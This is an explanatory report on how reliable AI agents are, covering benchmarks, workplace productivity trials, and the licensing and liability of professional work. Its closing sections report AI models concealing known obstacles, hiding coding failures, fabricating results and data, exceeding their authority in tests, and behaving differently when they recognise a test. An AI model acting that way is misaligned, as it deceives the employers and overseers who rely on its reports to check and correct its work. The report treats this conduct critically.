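Later data support the general pattern in Ord's model but not its exact formula. Given GPT-5's 50% horizon, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25 minutes. On OpenAI's research assignments, agents completed 46% at one length. The formula predicts that they would complete only about 21% at twice that length, but they completed 35%. Success thus seems to start falling sooner than the model predicts, then to fall more slowly.

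The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Difficult tasks lower the success rate even at short lengths, while some long tasks are still easy. Fithian's result also conflicts with a constant failure rate per minute, under which an agent with a 16-hour horizon would be about 15 times as likely to fail a 30-minute task as a 2-minute one.

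The 14-minute figure is therefore an illustration, and the true 99% horizon could be shorter. If METR's curve for GPT-5 kept the same shape, it would reach 99% at about 30 seconds, whereas Ord's formula gives two minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Success on every attempt

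Researchers can measure consistency more directly by giving an agent the same task several times. A measure called pass^*k* counts a task as solved only if all *k* attempts succeed. The more lenient pass@*k* requires at least one success.

AA-AnalystAgent uses pass^5 as its main score. The benchmark has 80 private questions in 14 fields, including health care spending, financial models and weather data. Agents can run code and search the web, and each answer is either right or wrong. Artificial Analysis chose pass^5 for its strictness because, if an agent is right only some of the time, someone still has to verify its answers, "which is the work the agent was meant to remove".

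Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* tests each model five times on 80 questions. In August 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81% of the questions at least once but only 41% on all five attempts. GPT-5.5 had the best average on a single attempt, at 66%, but Claude Opus 5 solved more questions on all five attempts, 54% to GPT-5.5's 50%. By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score for all five attempts, at 62.5%, or 50 questions. That is seven more than Opus 5 solved, a gain small enough that luck could explain some of it.

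If Astra's errors were independent and all the questions equally hard, it would need to be right about 91% of the time on each attempt to get 62.5% of the questions right five times in a row (0.91^5 is about 0.625). Its actual single-attempt score is between 62.5% and 71.3%, because 71.3% is the best of any model. An agent with a 71.3% chance on every question would get only about 18% of them right five times in a row. Astra gets 50 questions right every time, and on the other 30 its attempts succeed less than a quarter of the time on average.

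Running Astra several times and comparing the answers would be a less dependable way to find its mistakes than it seems, because the agent could misread a document the same way each time and give matching wrong answers.

A single run can also hide differences between models. In the engineering study of impossible problems, GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one set on every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs. Yet the gap between the two models' first scores was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

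*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent 14 models were between runs, how well they coped with small changes, how predictable their failures were and how much harm those failures did. It found that reliability had improved only slightly despite large gains in ability. Those models are now old, and Astra's results suggest that consistency has since improved, at least in data analysis and engineering.

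### How reliable are professionals?

Human professionals are not perfectly reliable either, but few studies have tested them in the same way as AI. Artificial Analysis's announcement of AA-AnalystAgent includes no human score, so it is unclear whether an ordinary analyst would get more or less than 62.5% of the questions right five times in a row. This would be hard to test because people would remember the questions from their first attempt.

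METR's human testers sometimes gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours, as emptysqua.re notes in a review of the original study. METR leaves these failures out when it calculates the length of a task. ErnestScribbler found that including them raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because some tasks were harder for people than their official lengths implied. Ord noticed that the testers' success fell more slowly with task length than his model predicts, perhaps because people are better at recovering from earlier mistakes. The comparison with AI isn't entirely fair, since the AI had no time limit and people might have done better on projects they knew.

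Other evidence comes from professionals' ordinary work. Raymond Panko's review of decades of research, *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, found mistakes in at least 1% of formula cells, even in carefully made spreadsheets. At a 1% error rate, a spreadsheet with 30 independent formulas has about a 74% chance of being free of errors, the same as the agent with 99% reliability per step. In medicine, Hardeep Singh and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about 5% of American adults who receive outpatient care experience a diagnostic error each year.

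A radiology study came closer to a repeated-attempt test. Hani Abujudeh and colleagues (2010) asked experienced radiologists to reread abdominal and pelvic scans without seeing the original reports. The new reading differed in a major way from a colleague's earlier report in 26% of cases, and from the radiologist's own earlier report in 32%. The study was small, and a difference doesn't show which reading was wrong, but the results suggest that some experts would also score poorly if they had to give the same answer every time.

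Professions manage these errors partly by having someone else check the work. A second accountant has different habits and experience, so they may notice what the first one missed. A second copy of the same model is more likely to repeat the first copy's mistakes. A firm that replaced both accountants with one model could therefore lose much of the benefit of checking, even if the model made fewer mistakes than either accountant.

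## Trials and records from real workplaces

Checking an AI system's work takes time, so a system that does well on a benchmark may save a firm much less work than its score suggests. Workplace studies include that time, along with the waiting, rewriting and wasted effort that benchmarks leave out. Most recent studies cover software engineering, where Suleyman thought his forecast had already come true. Programmers now produce far more code with AI, but the output of finished software has risen much less. There is less evidence for law, consulting and medicine, and most of it concerns older AI systems.

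### Randomised trials with programmers

In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses AI, or on which tasks, so keen users and easy tasks don't all end up on one side of the comparison. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

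Developers now use much stronger agents, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. The developers' misjudgement still matters because many claims about AI and productivity depend on what users believe.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

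METR thinks these results probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

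A few missing tasks like that can hide the whole benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but 2 with AI. AI reduces the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer withholds the last task, the trial shows no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, gives an overall speedup of 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on context. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit had grown.

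In its newest experiment, METR avoided the problem by letting everyone use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant a model. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program, which gives a model further training. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. If Opus 4.6 was already saving people time, the gain over working without AI would be larger. But a program's running time is easy to measure, so the participants and their agents always knew whether they were making progress, while a lawyer drafting a brief has no such measure.

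### Trials in law, consulting and medicine

Most published estimates of AI's effect on productivity fall between 15% and 50%, according to a review cited in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). Most of these estimates are for chatbots and autocomplete tools rather than agents.

In law, Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz gave 60 law students four assignments in 2023, to complete with or without GPT-4. Using the model saved between 12% of the time on a client memo and 32% on a contract, but improved quality only slightly. Schwarcz and other colleagues ran a similar trial in 2025 with 127 students and two newer systems. This time AI improved the quality of work on several tasks and raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most. Students using OpenAI's o1-preview invented more facts and citations than those working without AI, while those using Vincent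 AI, a legal product that looks up its sources, invented about as few. The improvement between the two trials is encouraging, but the assignments were fictional and no client could question the work.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher. The researchers also designed a business problem that the model would probably get wrong, because the answer depended on comparing a spreadsheet with interview notes. Without AI, 84% of consultants solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI. A current model might well solve that problem, but experienced consultants could not tell when to distrust a plausible answer, and that difficulty remains.

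Doctors have tried AI in their daily work, mostly for limited jobs. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, 238 doctors used either one of two programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, or no program. One program, Nabla, reduced the time spent on each note by about 10%, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no clear difference. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, tested AI in a more important role, warning clinicians when a decision looked wrong. Across almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI had an interest in that result. The system also gave a second opinion to clinicians, so the study doesn't show that it could have seen the patients alone.

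### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. Productivity meant each engineer's number of accepted pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

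Output did double, from an average of 21.2 pull requests per developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But part of that increase happened across the company for reasons other than AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with one another in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by 46%. Other statistical methods gave average effects between 14% and 42%. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

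He and colleagues found little sign that developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain in output. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months, so a trial of a few weeks would have missed most of the gain.

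Reviewers also had more to check, with twice as many pull requests each, and the company turned to AI for much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But reversals include only the mistakes that someone notices and decides to undo, and people were looking at less of the code.

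This was close to an ideal workplace for AI, with no limit on how much developers could spend on it. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Even so, AI raised output by only 12% in software projects started before 2022, a gain that could be due to chance, compared with 44% in newer ones. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down, also used mature projects.

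### From code to finished software

Demirer and colleagues examined a longer part of the production process, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. This table gives their estimates for autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work independently.

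| What they counted | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, therefore rose 180%, while releases rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that comes after writing code, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, lower than the 0.5 in the earlier example of weak links. At that elasticity, with two equally important inputs, an unlimited supply of one would raise output by only about 26%.

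They also checked whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces they studied, including Apple's and Google's. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces, and a larger share of the apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

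The researchers work at universities but relied on internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells some of the tools. Microsoft would presumably have preferred a larger effect on releases. The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, where an AI agent might save a lot of work without producing anything for an app store.

### What AI companies report about themselves

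Anthropic has published some of the largest figures about AI at work. Its share prospectus reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that the daily amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the prospectus does not define a contribution or specify how much of the code went into use without human changes. The figures come from internal records that no outsider has verified, and Anthropic sells the tool they describe.

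Demirer and colleagues estimate that 17 times as much code led to 1.3 times as many releases, so 45 times as much code could mean a far smaller gain in useful work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate that kind of gain using an earlier report that Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. His calculation assumes that AI code is as good and as concise as human code, which is doubtful, and some of his colleagues disagree with the result.

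Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completed most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company applied a scale devised by Epoch AI to its internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models did the rating. People were involved in every area that Anthropic measured.

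In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on company data and interviews. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

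Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Their answers came from informal polls on Slack, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. The answers don't necessarily contradict the twofold estimate, because a researcher who writes programs 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a computer to finish an experiment, and may run experiments that teach the company little.

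Other ways of asking users produce smaller numbers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team's output were proportional to its size, that answer would imply agents multiplied output by at least 1.7.

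Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 publicly visible changes accepted into OpenAI's Codex software. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes from that day would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. These estimates also come from AI models, and they measure how hard the changes were to make rather than whether anyone needed them.

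### Lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers

Chatbot usage records give a rough idea of adoption in the professions Suleyman named. Somerstep and colleagues matched about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations to O\*NET tasks. In the United States, people in business and finance used the chatbot more than their share of employment would suggest. Legal services had the least use among white-collar fields, as in Anthropic's own data. AI use extended to at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's earlier figures.

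These figures have serious limits. The official classification of occupations puts accountants, project management specialists and marketing specialists in one broad group, so an average for business and finance can't show which of them use AI most. Many of the conversations were with models as old as GPT-3.5, and lawyers may keep client matters out of a public chatbot. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in June that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, since agents now do much of the work outside chat.

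Accountancy has better evidence from inside firms. In 2025, Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, spent less time entering data and reported supporting more clients. Firms and accountants chose whether to use AI, so the users may have been better organised to begin with. Even if the benefit is real, AI did not replace the accountants, who still had to correct the system when its confidence in how to classify a payment was low.

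Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people usually planned the work while Claude decided how to carry it out. Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew their field well. This suggests that a good accountant currently gets more from an agent than a client who uses one instead of hiring an accountant. Anthropic sells to both groups, and it can more easily see what happens in a session than whether the work was useful afterwards.

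#### Measured and announced job losses

Employment records so far show small or disputed effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay and hours records. The 11 occupations studied included accountants, lawyers and marketing professionals, but not project managers. Two years after ChatGPT's release, users reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The results ruled out average changes of more than about 2%.

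American payroll data give more reason for concern about new graduates. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated in August 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. Firms may well be giving AI the routine work they used to give juniors. But the decline began in late 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after a hiring boom, so AI is probably not the only cause.

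Both studies end before the agents of 2026, so neither rules out larger losses since then. But they measure employment, which employers' announcements do not. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 1.2 million American job cuts in 2025, and employers gave AI as a reason for about 55,000 of them. An employer who cites AI may mean that AI now does the work, that the cuts will pay for computers, or that AI will, they hope, do the work later. Employers that have lost customers also have an incentive to blame AI, because investors tend to prefer companies that have become more efficient. Others may avoid mentioning AI because it would anger their staff. The count could therefore be higher or lower than the number of jobs lost to AI.

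Heavy use of AI doesn't always reduce employment. Since April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the company's standard prices, has exceeded its monthly personnel costs, excluding share-based pay, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Its workforce grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, while demand for its products grew even faster. An accountancy firm whose clients need one tax return a year can't expect similar growth in demand.

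### Why workplaces and benchmarks disagree

Benchmarks often give credit for work that an employer would reject. In March 2026, METR examined solutions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real software and must pass automated tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. Some of those might be easy to fix after a reviewer comments on them, but reviewing takes people's time, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers could not keep up.

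Slow adoption reduces the benefit further. Suppose AI could cut 16 hours of an accountant's 40-hour week to 4, including the time for checking. That would save 12 hours, or 30% of the week. If only half of a firm's accountants use AI, and only for half of the suitable work, the average saving across the firm falls to 3 hours, or 7.5%, even though the AI is equally capable. This may partly explain why Danish workers saved so little time while law students in a trial, who had to use the system they were given, saved much more.

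The choice of tasks can bias the results in either direction. Benchmark designers prefer self-contained tasks, which suit AI. Developers in METR's study withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most, which would understate its benefit. In ordinary work, people give AI the jobs it does well, so the saving on those jobs can't be extrapolated to the rest of their work.

Workplace studies also take so long that the models they describe are often out of date. The consulting trial used a model from 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2026. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, before Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra were released. A recent benchmark can therefore be a better guide to what AI can do today, even if an older workplace study is a better guide to how much of that ability reaches clients.

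Some of the extra output has little value. A marketing team that produces ten times as many advertisements won't get ten times as many customers, just as more apps did not lead to more app use. Counting drafts, lines of code or hours saved would not show how much of the extra output is useful.

### Slow institutions or incomplete tests?

Optimists think offices have not yet adapted to the technology. Researchers who studied developers using AI compare the present with the 1970s to 1990s, when computers raised productivity only after firms had trained people and reorganised their work. Their results fit this comparison, since most of the gain came months after developers first used AI. If the same is true elsewhere, today's small effects on law and accountancy could become large even without better models. A firm might reorganise its work by, for example, no longer sending every AI draft through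 three levels of approval designed for junior staff.

Sceptics answer that benchmarks leave out the hardest part of a professional's work. Software companies have used AI for several years, but it still helps them much less at the stages that need human judgement. Recent tests of office work also support this view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI had good reason to want the models to succeed, and no large bureaucracy to hinder them. But a research organisation's work may be harder for AI than a typical office's.

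Anthropic is a difficult case for the optimists. Its staff estimated their gains at 12-fold, but progress was only about twofold. Slow adoption probably doesn't explain most of that difference, because the staff know the tools as well as anyone and cost does not seem to have held them back. The gap could be smaller in an accountancy firm, because accounting doesn't depend on scarce computing power as AI research does.

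Both explanations probably apply to software. Gains that build up over months support the optimists, and the weak results in older projects support the sceptics, because old software depends on unwritten knowledge that benchmarks omit. For the professions Suleyman named, the available studies are too old or too narrow to show which explanation matters more.

Better evidence would have to separate improvements in the models from improvements in how firms use them. He and colleagues tried to do this by looking for jumps in output after new models came out. But when they tested a made-up release date, in a month with no new model, they found a jump as large as those after real releases. A firm could settle the matter more directly by giving some teams a new model while others kept the old one for a year. If the teams with the old model continued to improve, that would mean their working methods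 had been limiting them.

Employers could also give an agent everything a new employee gets, including files, software, access to colleagues and several months to learn, then have managers judge its work without knowing who did it. If the agent still failed, poor access and hasty adoption would no longer be good explanations, and the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

New firms may provide the most useful test, because they have no old procedures to change. If an accountancy firm that started in 2026 could serve several times as many clients per accountant as its older rivals, with no more corrected returns or complaints, the most likely explanation for the small effects elsewhere would be that institutions are slow to change. If it had to hire accountants at nearly the usual rate as it took on clients, the benchmarks would probably have left out some of the work that accountants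 do.

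## Conduct, liability and licences

Professionals have legal duties as well as skills, and an AI system could match an accountant's work without being able to take on those duties. An accountancy firm that ran mostly on AI would still need someone who may legally sign an audit. Licensing protects only some of the work in the four professions that Suleyman named. In the United States, lawyers need a licence and so do accountants who sign audits, but anyone can keep a company's books, manage a project or run an advertising campaign.

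### What the law expects of a professional

A licence is the state's permission to do work that unlicensed people may not do. Licence holders must meet a standard of care by working as skilfully and carefully as a reasonably competent colleague would. A client harmed by worse work can sue for negligence, and insurance helps ensure there is money to pay the claim. Professionals must also keep clients' secrets and avoid conflicts of interest. A court or licensing board can discipline those who misbehave, in the worst cases by barring them from the profession.

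| Requirement | Could a model meet it? | Could its maker or user meet it? | What a statute could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | It might pass the exams, but boards license people and firms | A licensed professional can use the model and sign the work | Create a licence or an exemption for AI |
| Standard of care | Its work could be good enough | Either could owe damages if the work is not | Set the standard and decide who pays |
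| Duties to the client | It can follow the rules but has no legal duties | A firm can accept the duties and answer for a breach | Protect a client's conversations with AI |
| Insurance | No, because it owns nothing | Yes, if an insurer will sell a policy | Make cover compulsory |
| Discipline | Its developer can retrain or withdraw it | A regulator can fine a company or suspend a professional | Let a regulator suspend a model |

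Most of the obstacles in the table come from the model's legal status rather than its ability. After the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

A client who gets legal advice from an AI can have less protection than one who consults a lawyer, however good the advice. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in New York that prosecutors could use documents that a fraud defendant had prepared with Claude. Conversations with a lawyer about legal advice are normally privileged, but Claude is not a lawyer. A legislature could extend the privilege to AI, but it would have to decide whether to include every consumer chatbot.

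Insurance is easier to arrange for a narrow service than for a general one. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic, a company whose AI handles prescription renewals, had bought malpractice cover for the system. Insurers normally rely on doctors making different mistakes at different times. If thousands of clinics use one model, a single fault could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

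### Invented citations

Courts have the most experience deciding who is responsible for AI's mistakes, because lawyers sometimes file documents citing cases that language models invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, lawyers relied on ChatGPT for a brief in a passenger's injury claim. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten invented cases in that dispute. The judge saw nothing improper in lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but held that they must check what they file. He fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the false opinions.

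The count has since grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the database had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software company. That is about five new cases a day. The total includes cases involving people who represented themselves. It can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. Some of the increase probably comes from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

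Penalties vary widely. In May 2026 a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000 over one invented case, required further legal training and had the order sent to the client and the state bar, according to Charlotin. In *Johnson v. Dunn* in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the bar because she thought fines were failing as a deterrent.

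Better tools reduce the problem but don't remove the duty to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research products that look up their sources still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer systems make fewer such errors. The library also describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Someone must give that assurance whether a lawyer, a trainee or a model wrote the brief.

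### When does software practise law or medicine?

Publishing general legal information needs no licence, but applying the law to one person's situation usually does. A chatbot can do both in the same conversation, so the distinction is hard to apply to it.

In October 2025 OpenAI tried to stay within licensing rules by prohibiting users from providing tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The insurer had to pay lawyers to answer her filings. OpenAI rejects the allegation. If the insurer's theory succeeded, a developer could be liable for unlicensed practice even when its terms told users to consult a lawyer.

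Regulators have mostly acted on narrower grounds, such as misleading advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission's order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", became final in February 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and stop claiming that its product performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

Some states restrict AI's role in health care by law. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, although licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. Better evidence of safety would not lift the ban unless the legislature changed the law. A California law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

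A regulator can accept an AI service without licensing the AI itself. In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority did this in May 2025 when it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm with very few lawyers that uses AI to help businesses recover small unpaid debts. The system may not propose case law, clients approve each step, and named solicitors are accountable for the result. Licensing such a firm is far from replacing the profession, but it could still reduce the number of lawyers that debt recovery needs.

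### Utah's prescription pilot

The clearest attempt to let AI act without a professional's signature began in Utah in January 2026, with a pilot of Doctronic's system. The system can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. A licensed clinician must have already prescribed the drug, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The system checks the patient's identity and looks for reasons not to renew. It passes uncertain cases to a clinician, and the pilot excludes high-risk drugs, as Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reported at the launch.

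According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms. The state did not give the company's AI prescription-renewal system a medical licence. Such arrangements last one to three years. The contract lets the state hold the company responsible, but only for a narrow service under conditions the state can withdraw.

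The AI also had to start under supervision, with doctors reviewing its output for the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported after the first five months that doctors were still checking every case. The system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. This means that in about 6.5% of all cases, the reviewing doctor disagreed with the AI's recommendation to renew. Some of those doctors may have been too cautious, but they also worked for Doctronic, which had an interest in their agreeing with the AI. The state has begun an independent review.

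Agreement with doctors is also a weak test of safety. If 250 patients had their prescriptions renewed and none came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without serious harm. Doctronic's earlier evidence doesn't show that renewals are safe either. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a company study in which Doctronic's AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care cases and chose a compatible treatment in 99%, but safe renewal depends more on noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe.

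The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether to require that the AI have access to a patient's existing health record, and judges the benefits against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is sensible, because a busy doctor may not read the full record. But if the AI could read all of it in seconds, matching the busy doctor might be too low a standard.

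Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board said the pilot had blindsided them. The board wrote to the AI office in April to raise its concerns. Their complaint matters well beyond Utah because it shows that a state can legally bypass a profession's own regulator.

### Reporting problems and staying within instructions

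Professional conduct includes giving bad news. An accountant who can't find the March bank statements should tell the client before the client relies on the accounts. American lawyers must tell a current client about a serious mistake they have made. An employer who delegates work to an AI agent depends on the same honesty, because work with an undisclosed gap can look finished.

OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct, but OpenAI found them "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation released with the models in November, has a section on "blocker deception", where a blocker is something that stops the model from completing a task. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that the increase appeared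 in two tests. In one example, the file the model was supposed to edit was missing. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex reduced the problem.

The New Stack, a site for software developers, reported that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen (2026) points out in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* that the headline omits what Astra was compared with. An employer also needs the absolute rate in its own kind of work, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 20% to 40% are both doublings. Suppose a firm gives an agent 1,000 jobs a week, the agent meets an obstacle in 100 of them, and it conceals one obstacle in 50. The firm would have to check all 1,000 jobs to find the two with hidden gaps.

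An absolute rate exists for an older model and a broader kind of misconduct. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. This was a higher rate than its predecessor's. The figure can't be applied to GPT-6.2 or to accountancy, but it gives an idea of the scale. A firm that dismissed an employee for inventing results would not be reassured that such conduct was rare.

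In September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour during training and evaluation. In one, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI warned that the reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* remarked that a person who did such things in any other profession would not have much of a career. Agents have also exceeded their authority in tests.

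OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was not truthful with testers about what it had and hadn't done, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company planned to correct this with training that rewards the right behaviour. Its willingness to give up a release over the problem is to its credit, but the next version still concealed obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Epoch AI found that models overstated their results in research too, so the problem is not limited to coding.

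Tests may also misjudge how a model behaves at work, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The tests still helped to rank models, so a worse score for GPT-6.2 deserves attention even if the exact rate in an office differs.

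### Codes of conduct for models

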